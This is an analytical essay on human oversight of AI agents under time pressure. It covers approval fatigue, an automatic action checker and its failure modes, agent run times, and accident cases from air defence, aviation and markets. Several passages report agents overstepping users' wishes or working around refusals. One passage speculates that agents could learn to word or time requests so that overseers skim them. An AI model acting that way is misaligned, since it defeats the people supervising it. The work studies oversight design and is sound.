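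The automatic checker has a clear advantage when time is short. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program, which traces an agent's earlier steps, took a median of 24 milliseconds and detected 89 per cent of violations in a set of test cases. Escalating to such a program solves the time problem for any question the records can answer. When the evidence has gaps, the program returns "unknown", and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with the missing evidence listed. The storage question is harder, because no record would mark the format change as missing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include restoring the backup.

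### Separating lack of time, knowledge and attention

More time should help a person who is short of it, but someone who lacks knowledge needs more evidence or training, and someone who lacks attention needs fewer or more distinctive prompts. An experiment can separate these causes of poor performance only if it changes one and keeps the others fixed.

The timed experiments isolate the effect of time pressure. In the second alien experiment, people with and without the clocks had the same information, so the 18-point rise in over-reliance came from the clocks. The 41 per cent over-reliance that remained without clocks must have another cause. However, a visible clock also makes people rush. The hotel-review participants left ten seconds unused, so part of the harm may come from knowing about the deadline rather than from the deadline itself. An experiment could check this by cutting some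 people off at the same moment without showing them a countdown.

Hossain and colleagues used four displays to vary the information reviewers had. Showing more evidence cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55 to 33 per cent. The reviewers who still approved them had the relevant facts and no deadline, so they either did not read carefully or did not follow the reasoning. The experiment did not vary reviewers' background knowledge, and the displays could not supply it where it was missing.

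Anthropic's experiment separates habituation from the other causes if the dangerous command appeared at random points, because testers who saw it late in a session had as much time and as clear a danger as those who saw it early. It does not show why 83 per cent approved the command early in a session. Some may not have read it, some may not have known what it would do, and some may not have cared in a test environment. Asking testers who approved the command what it would have done would help tell these causes apart, because those who could answer had the knowledge and did not use it.

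None of these experiments sets a deadline for a question whose answer depends on something only the overseer knows. The storage case suggests how to design one that does. Half of a group of engineers would hear about the format change in the morning, among other news. In the afternoon, each would get the agent's question and have either five or fifteen minutes to answer, some after a run of routine prompts and some without. For some, the mismatches would be only in the design folders, and for others they would be in payroll too. If answers differed between these two patterns only among engineers given fifteen minutes, the others would have lacked time. If they differed only among engineers who had heard the news, the others would have lacked knowledge. If they differed only among engineers spared the routine prompts, the others would have lacked attention.

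Companies could run part of this on their own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers proposals that look harmless but are materially wrong, blocking them before they take effect, and recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse. For agents that act more independently, it recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. Adding a deadline to some of the planted proposals would test urgent decisions. Companies would have to do this sparingly, since reviewers who have been through several drills may mistake a real alarm for another one.

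## What people do when deployed agents ask for approval

A person at work may be in a meeting or asleep when an agent's question arrives, and nobody may ever check the reply. Experiments avoid both problems because the participant is already at the screen and the researchers know the right answer. The model of delay by Scerri and colleagues grew out of a workplace deployment.

### Office assistants with a five-minute limit

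The Electric Elves were software agents that a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute used for more than six months around 2000. Each researcher had an assistant named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order meals and volunteer its user to give a presentation. It contacted the user through a workstation, mobile phone or handheld computer.

Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but the other attendees also needed to know soon. Friday learned what to do in different circumstances from its user's past choices. It also asked which decisions the user wanted to make personally, and when one of those came up, it sent the user a question and waited.

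At first, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply. When one user never answered, colleagues went to the meeting room and sat there, so Friday's inaction wasted their time.

The researchers then set a timeout of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its best guess. This worked better until the assistants began running around the clock. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered within five minutes. Another volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give. The assistants had referred these decisions to their users because the users were better placed to make them, and five minutes without a reply did not improve the assistants' judgement.

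A third Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule left out the nuisance to the others. The timeout played no part. A single postponement of about four hours could have moved the meeting as far with one notice instead of nearly 50.

Acting without asking also caused problems. One Friday agent generalized too broadly from a few examples and cancelled its user's meeting with the division director.

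Scerri and colleagues blamed the rigid way control passed to the user and back to Friday, however much harm a mistake could do. Before cancelling the weekly meeting, Friday should have postponed it to give the user more time. It might eventually have learned the exceptions from more examples, but it would have needed a very large number. The replacement, which weighed the harm that waiting, mistakes and delays could cause, ran for several months and made thousands of decisions about when to ask. It often asked again if the user did not respond. Scerri and colleagues report that its decisions were consistently sensible, though they were judging their own system.

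### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Most of the recent figures on approval come from agents that write software. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, most of which concern a single command, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. A plan describes how the agent would carry out a whole task, and the user sees it before the work starts.

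One likely reason is the number of prompts. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who had a full log to read took a median of 39 seconds per request. At that pace, 100 prompts would take 65 minutes a day. They would take about 13 minutes at the eight seconds that Yan's participants averaged, which gives developers a strong reason to answer faster.

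A plan is also easier to judge than a command, because the user can compare it with what they wanted and does not have to work out what a command will do to the computer. The plan also arrives at the start, while the user is still thinking about the task.

Some rejections probably have little to do with danger. A user who likes nine of a plan's ten steps may reject it to get the tenth changed. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described going back and forth over a plan in this way, because changing it then is easier than changing the code later. Plans may also contain more mistakes than commands do.

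The two rates can't show which explanation matters most, because nobody knows how many of the requests should have been refused. If 3 per cent of commands were harmful, users who refuse 3 per cent could be refusing all of the harmful ones or none of them. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provided this information for dangerous commands, but there is no equivalent for plans, and users who reject 39 per cent of them may still miss important flaws. Anthropic also does not say how long people took to answer. Few of the prompts can have been urgent, since waiting for permission usually only delays a coding agent's work.

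Even so, the difference suggests that an agent's plan is a good place for pre-authorisations. The storage agent's half-hour freeze, for example, is in its plan for the week, so the engineer would consider it when people do seem to refuse things.

Claude Code users already approve many actions in advance, but seldom with particular cases in mind. In June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a common programming language run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

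### Handing the question to a faster reviewer

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making its automatic checker, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode is a form of escalation to a program that answers sooner than a person would.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the procedure. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without a check. For everything else, a language model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. The model reasons in writing and decides again only if its first verdict is to block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. This also saves time, since the agent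 does not have to write a justification and nobody has to read one.

The article gives error rates for an early version of this reviewer. On 10,000 actions from the work of Anthropic's own staff, the quick verdict alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and adding the second look cut that to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its user's wishes, the second look raised the share that got through from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent.

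In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may have asked the agent to clean up a proposed change to the code without saying that it could overwrite the project's history. A reviewer that sees only the session can't look up what the user wanted, just as it couldn't learn of the storage company's format change.

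When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, it would make 20 mistakes in about 5,000 such actions, although mistakes may well cluster in one awkward task. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that something unusual is happening. The user then has to judge the situation after not following the work for a long time, which is when an informed answer takes longest.

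If the agent is running in a mode with no user to ask, Claude Code ends the process instead. This is a safe default for most programming, but the storage system would keep copying.

Anthropic compared the checker with people in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the checker.

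This is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because users chose which mode to work in. Those who chose the checker may have been more experienced or had different tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily when the checker was on, its percentage would be lower even if it had prevented nothing.

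Some of Anthropic's customers follow its advice to review high-stakes changes themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the checker not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these examples don't show how common such care is.

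This division of labour works when a high-stakes change can wait for its reviewer, but in an emergency there is little time for review. A company that followed the advice exactly would send the storage agent's question to the engineer, who would have eight minutes to answer it and no recent practice in supervising the agent.

### What developers skip when they are in a hurry

Interviews help explain the approval rates. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

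| What respondents said about themselves | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim them | 34% |
| Check which file the request names | 32% |
| Focus on the command or the title | 25% |
| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning, for lack of time, from fatigue or because there is too much of it | 42% |

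These are self-reports and are probably flattering. In the same survey, 70 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully.

Deadlines reduce attention further. One interviewee, describing a task due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything" and that he would test the result and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Both deadlines came from the person's own work, so an overseer can be short of time even when the agent can wait for an answer.

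People do save some of their attention for risky requests. In the survey, 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 64 per cent at unexpected ones. This is a sensible way to use limited time. If a hurried reader looks at the title and the file names, an agent with an urgent question could put the decisive facts there. A request titled "Freeze writes: 214 mismatches, all in design folders" might help the storage engineer remember the format change within seconds.

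Salerno and colleagues also suggest that an approval prompt should state whether the user can undo the action, and how. That would help a person with little time decide which questions to spend it on. They warn against software that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future, because a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

An agent may also interpret a refusal more narrowly than the person meant it. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. He could not tell whether that method respected his refusals. When time is short, the agent has little chance to ask what a refusal covers, so an engineer who refuses a freeze needs a way to say whether other methods of stopping the copying are also forbidden.

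In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who were experienced users of agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers rarely watched an agent at work. Afterwards, many assumed that it had followed its plan, so they reviewed the plan instead of the code. Others relied on whether the code passed its tests, or glanced over a summary of the changes.

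Another shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer said he usually had to trust the model when it used a software library that was new to him. Informed answers take longest on such subjects because the overseer has the most to learn first. People who check less in these cases therefore lose protection when they need it most.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, which made close supervision easier to skip. Agents now do much longer tasks, so a glance at the end covers much less of the work.

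### How long agents run, and how long they wait

Whether an overseer is nearby when an urgent question comes depends partly on how long the agent has been working alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the desk when it ended. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. After 45 minutes, the user has probably moved on to other work.

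Since then, periods without supervision have become much longer. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. If it had hit an emergency at 2 a.m., the engineer would have taken hours to notice its question.

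Agents also stop for reasons other than approval. In the February data, they stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), then to gather test results (21 per cent). Requests for approval or confirmation made up 11 per cent. A choice between approaches takes longer to answer than an approval prompt, because the person has to understand at least two options and how they differ.

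Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, and it suggests that people can stop approving each step and still supervise. But interrupting requires someone to be watching, so this method doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight. Only about a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

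In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own staff, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents employees worked with interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee did. Reading everything these agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can do.

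Press accounts of the study differ on how much time agents spend waiting. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, writes that an agent spends 80 per cent of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80 per cent as the share of delays that come from waiting for people, which would not show how long the delays last. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports that agents spend more time waiting than working, which fits Dominguez's account better. He adds that the paper does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

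The six-to-one ratio probably matters little for most questions, since an idle agent costs almost nothing and its task can wait. It matters more when a question is urgent. Suppose six agents each ask one question an hour, at random times, and each answer takes the person five minutes. The person then spends half of every hour answering, and a new question waits an average of two and a half minutes before they start on it. In the storage case, the short explanation left three minutes to spare, and the average wait would use up most of that. With 12 agents, the person would have no time for anything else and the queue would keep growing.

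A company can avoid some of this delay by putting urgent questions first in the queue, as long as agents correctly identify which ones are urgent. This ordering does not help an engineer who has to switch from a different problem.

### Whether fewer questions would help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce more material than a person can follow and interrupt with frequent routine requests, so people start approving by reflex. As the agent does more of the work, the person practises less and loses both the skill to judge it and a sense of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which automation leaves people the rare cases it has made them least prepared to handle.

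Third, they argue that the damage may feed back into the agents. If developers train or evaluate agents on whether users approve, quick approvals by tired people count as success. The agents would gradually learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests, which get still less scrutiny. An agent that could predict what its overseer tends to miss might choose its wording or timing accordingly.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Reflexive approval is well supported. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. That decline happened within single sessions, so it shows flagging attention rather than a loss of skill, which would take much longer to measure. Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals could feed back into training, but they call this a potential loop.

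If they are right, an overseer who is out of practice needs more time to reach an informed answer to an urgent question, and one who is used to approving spends less time on it.

One reply is that agents should ask fewer and better-chosen questions, which Mitchell and colleagues include in their own remedy. They would have people review only the decisions that need human judgement and let software check the rest. Agents would submit related actions for review in one batch. Before a consequential step, they would offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Users reject plans more readily than commands, which gives this approach some support because a plan is a batch of related decisions that comes up rarely.

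Asking fewer questions should end habituation, but it could leave people even less familiar with the agent's work. An engineer who gets one question a month from the storage agent will probably read it, but may know little about what the agent has been doing. The message then has to supply all the context, so it takes longer to read. Cutting routine prompts could therefore lead people to read a larger share of urgent questions but have time to understand a smaller share.

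Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that companies watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that monitoring reviews this way is a kind of workplace surveillance, and that people may game it, for example by leaving a prompt open for a minute without reading it.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can assess search results at leisure, while an agent asks for authority to act on a plan already under way. The reply is strongest for emergencies, which are too rare for people to learn from by repetition. It's weaker for everyday supervision, where the rising rate of interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some people do adapt.

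Better explanations are another common proposal. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they are part of the solution, but point out that users seldom read explanations closely and that no explanation helps someone worn out by a long session. For long-running and high-stakes work, they suggest that several people take shifts so that whoever receives the question is rested. If an agent runs all night, shifts would also mean that someone is awake to see the question.

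## Accidents and emergencies in which a person had seconds or minutes

Records of AI agents contain few emergencies, so we can learn little from them about how well people answer when waiting does harm. People in air defence, aviation, financial markets and emergency medicine have had to make such urgent decisions for decades, and investigators have reconstructed some cases almost second by second. In three of the four cases below, a person had to decide in less time than it would have taken to understand the situation. In the other, a stock-futures crash, an exchange's computer stopped trading automatically.

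### One minute at a missile battery

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. On 23 March 2003, local time, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. The battery had sent the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

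The computer had assigned the wrong symbol because a Tornado beginning its descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. They were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted check.

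The Patriot crew could have doubted the symbol only if they had known how loose the criteria for it were and that friendly aircraft were using that route to land. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The British board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

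The crew had a one-minute limit only because the Tornado had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. A real missile could have hit the battery if they had waited, but the Tornado was no threat, and the board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The storage engineer has the same difficulty, since the eight-minute deadline is real only if the agent's diagnosis is right.

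Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked, but that this was never included in the operators' training. He adds that the Army's own inquiry criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over judgement. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

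The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, compared the nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. A system that mistook one in 4,500 of those flights for a missile would raise as many false alarms as true ones. US Patriot units fired on eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. The Tornado was the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile, so that symbol was wrong the only time they acted on it. The ballistic-missile symbol was right in nine of ten engagements. A crew who knew only that the system was generally reliable had no reason to treat the two symbols differently.

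### A pause that ended in a launch

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises it, so it holds fire if the crew does nothing. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The British summary says the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, while Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootings. The distinction between modes may have mattered little in practice, since Hawley concludes from 35 years of work on Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

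After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people time for a second look. This delay action failed within two weeks. Radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

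The standby order had only postponed the default action. The officer either did not know that ending the pause would trigger a launch or forgot it under pressure. A freeze on the storage system would carry the same risk if the agent's default were to restore the backup. An engineer who lifted the freeze so that colleagues could save their work might set off the restore, unless the agent waited for separate permission to restore.

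The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. This form of escalation, with refusal as the default, protects friendly aircraft. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have caused.

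The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews should question the system, and reports that later training taught them how to do so. But he still thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in correctly. The general who asked him to investigate had described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley also doesn't want to remove the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm any crew that had to approve each shot.

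### Opposite orders over Lake Constance

On 1 July 2002, nine months before the Patriot crew trusted a machine that was wrong, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow and a Boeing cargo jet collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew had overruled a machine that was right, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The two units coordinate, so if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, gives the timeline.

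| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys within two seconds |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
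| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent to the controller, who does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to resolve the contradiction. One of the pilots noticed it almost at once and said that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second instruction interrupted the discussion, and the crew continued down. The pilot was right, but he did not object forcefully enough to change the decision in the time left. He had no official role on that flight, and the investigators thought that the captain's authority over him left little room for argument.

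To choose correctly, the captain had to know that TCAS was also sending the Boeing down and that the controller could not know this. The controller's radar picture updated only every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller had turned to another screen to deal with an aircraft landing at a different airport. He was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left.

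The aircraft were closing at about 365 metres a second, and at night neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or distance by sight until the last few seconds. The captain had never faced a real TCAS order, and his airline had no simulator in which to practise responding to one.

### How the rule became clear

The crew had no time to work out what was happening. They could have relied on written rules instead, but the rules contradicted one another. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions, yet it prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. Guidance for European airlines said that a pilot who received conflicting orders should follow TCAS, but it was not binding on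 either aircraft.

The disagreement continued after the accident. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that European officials thought international rules already required pilots to obey TCAS, while Russian officials expected their pilots to consider the orders from both TCAS and the controller and decide for themselves. The BFU concluded that TCAS could work only if every crew worldwide followed it without delay. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

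In October 2002 the German investigators recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, make this explicit, and it changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order. A later version of the software is also better at reversing its orders when one aircraft does not comply. The version on board in 2002 needed a gap of more than 100 feet to reverse an order, and the two aircraft were closer than that as they descended.

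The new rule authorises every future crew in advance to follow TCAS, so a pilot no longer has to work out in 36 seconds which adviser knows more. Following a false TCAS alarm also does little harm, since the aircraft climbs or descends a little and then returns to its original height. Trusting Patriot without question was a similar rule, but a mistaken launch could not be undone. The Patriot computer also had less information than some people did, such as the controllers who knew where friendly aircraft were, while TCAS had better information than anyone else in the few seconds that mattered.

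An AI agent could similarly receive conflicting orders after an escalation. If the storage agent contacts the head of storage because the engineer is slow to answer, the engineer may refuse the freeze just as the head of storage approves it. A company can decide beforehand whose answer counts, but in the time available at Überlingen, the agent could not have waited for the two people to discuss it.

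### Five seconds without trading

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the regulators' explanation. A fund manager had set a program to sell E-Mini contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them. For lack of other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, and the program counted these trades as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If these trades doubled the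 volume, it would sell 1,800, even though there were no new buyers.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 E-Mini contracts and bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. It is designed to act when falling prices are about to set off a chain of automatic sales. Traders could place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

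Nobody could have diagnosed the crash in five seconds. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and share trading respectively, took 12 days to publish preliminary findings and 147 days to publish the final report, according to the dates on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. The pause could still help because it interrupted the process that was pushing the price down. With no trades, the selling program had no new volume to follow and others had no falling price to react to. Each buyer could separately notice that the price was low and place an order without knowing why it had dropped.

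The selling program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The pause had therefore left the original cause in place and removed only the conditions that made it so harmful.

### What remains disputed about the pause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and so has an interest in praising its safeguard, says the pause led to the rally by letting traders supply the missing orders. According to the minutes of a joint meeting of the regulators' advisers, published by the CFTC and SEC (2010), the recovery was due "in part" to the pause. The price reached its low for the day just as trading stopped, which is consistent with the pause having helped. But a very low price attracts buyers by itself, and we can't know how the market would have moved that day without the pause.

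The pause also did less than prices alone suggest. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders waiting in the market stayed much lower than normal. Individual shares, which the pause did not cover, had their own crisis at about the same time, and some traded for a penny.

The cause is in dispute too. A trading firm quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* denied that its trades were disruptive, pointing out that the E-Mini rallied while the firm was trading. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said that no single factor was responsible. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, but people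 still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

This uncertainty doesn't make the pause a bad idea, because it had so little downside. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for more "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

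Like the pause, the storage agent's freeze stops the spread without anyone having to know the cause. But thousands of traders could end the market's problem by placing ordinary orders, while the storage system has one engineer, who, when the freeze ends, still has to decide whether the files are corrupt.

### Consent during a heart attack

Doctors who want to enrol a patient in a trial during a heart attack need an answer within minutes, because heart muscle dies while an artery stays blocked and a long explanation can delay treatment. HERO-2, a trial published in 2001, compared two drugs that prevent blood clots in about 17,000 people having heart attacks. All of them also received a drug to dissolve the clot they already had. To give an informed answer, a patient had to understand the risks, that their drug would be chosen at random, and that they could refuse and still be treated.

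In a 2003 *Lancet* paper, Williams, French and White reported how 399 patients approached for the HERO-2 trial had decided whether to take part. Only 18 per cent had read the information sheet before deciding. Those who agreed were more likely than those who refused to report that they had understood the information at least partly. These reports do not show how much the patients understood, since research on explanations suggests that people often overestimate their own understanding. Patients who had not read the sheet may still have known something about the trial, because staff usually explain a trial aloud as well.

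Few patients could have done much better, because reading a long sheet takes minutes and these readers were frightened and in pain. A written explanation that meets every requirement for full information may go almost unused in an emergency.

Patients who refused or could not answer received the hospital's usual treatment by default, so silence did no obvious harm. Doctors can therefore ask a short question first and give the full explanation later, when the patient is stable and can still leave the trial. Leaving only partly reverses the early answer, because nobody can take back a dose already given. Some countries allow certain emergency research without prior consent.

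Consent also lets patients decide what happens to their own bodies, and a hurried "yes" does not fully serve that purpose even if the treatment works. An approval prompt usually has no such purpose, and an engineer's approval matters mainly because it should lead to a better decision about the files.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Time available | What the person had to understand | Default | Outcome |
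|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 minute | That the symbol could be wrong, and why a friendly aircraft might not reply | Fire in automatic mode, hold fire in semi-automatic mode | Two deaths |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds after the TCAS order | That TCAS was sending the other aircraft down and the controller did not know | None that was clear, because the rules conflicted | 71 deaths |
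| E-Mini futures | 5-second pause | Only that the price was low | Trading stops, then resumes | Prices recovered, though the pause's share of the credit is uncertain |
| HERO-2 consent | Minutes | How the trial worked, its risks and the right to refuse | Usual treatment outside the trial | 18 per cent read the sheet before deciding |

The time available does not explain which cases ended badly. The five-second pause was the shortest period, yet it probably helped, because people needed to understand very little and a mistaken pause did almost no harm. The patients had longer than either crew and mostly decided without reading, but the treatment they would otherwise receive was acceptable. In the two accidents, a wrong decision was irreversible and each crew needed a fact that they could not get from inside their control station or cockpit. Thinking for a few more seconds would not have supplied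 it, although the Patriot's symbol would probably have been corrected if the flight had continued slightly longer.

### Where the comparison with an AI agent fails

All these systems raised questions that their designers had foreseen. A Patriot operator knew what the symbol for an anti-radiation missile meant, and a pilot knew how to respond to "climb". An AI agent can work on almost any system and may ask about a problem that its overseer has never heard of. The overseer then has to learn what the question means before answering it. Nobody can train for such a question, or write a rule as specific as the one on TCAS, without knowing what sort of question to expect.

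Training for foreseen questions can work very well. The same Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Both accidents happened when a familiar signal appeared in a situation the training had not covered, either an aircraft with failed identification equipment or two trusted sources that disagreed. Hawley reports that in later tests of Patriot software, crews still had similar incidents, particularly when events departed from the script. An agent's unfamiliar question is already outside the overseer's training, so the accident records are more likely to understate the overseer's difficulty than to exaggerate it.

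In other ways the agent's overseer is better off than a Patriot crew, which got a symbol, or pilots, who get a word or two from TCAS. An agent can state its evidence, admit that a change of file format would look the same, and answer a follow-up question. Reading this takes time, but it may help the overseer notice what is missing. Unlike an aircraft in flight, many of the systems that agents control can also be frozen while people confer.

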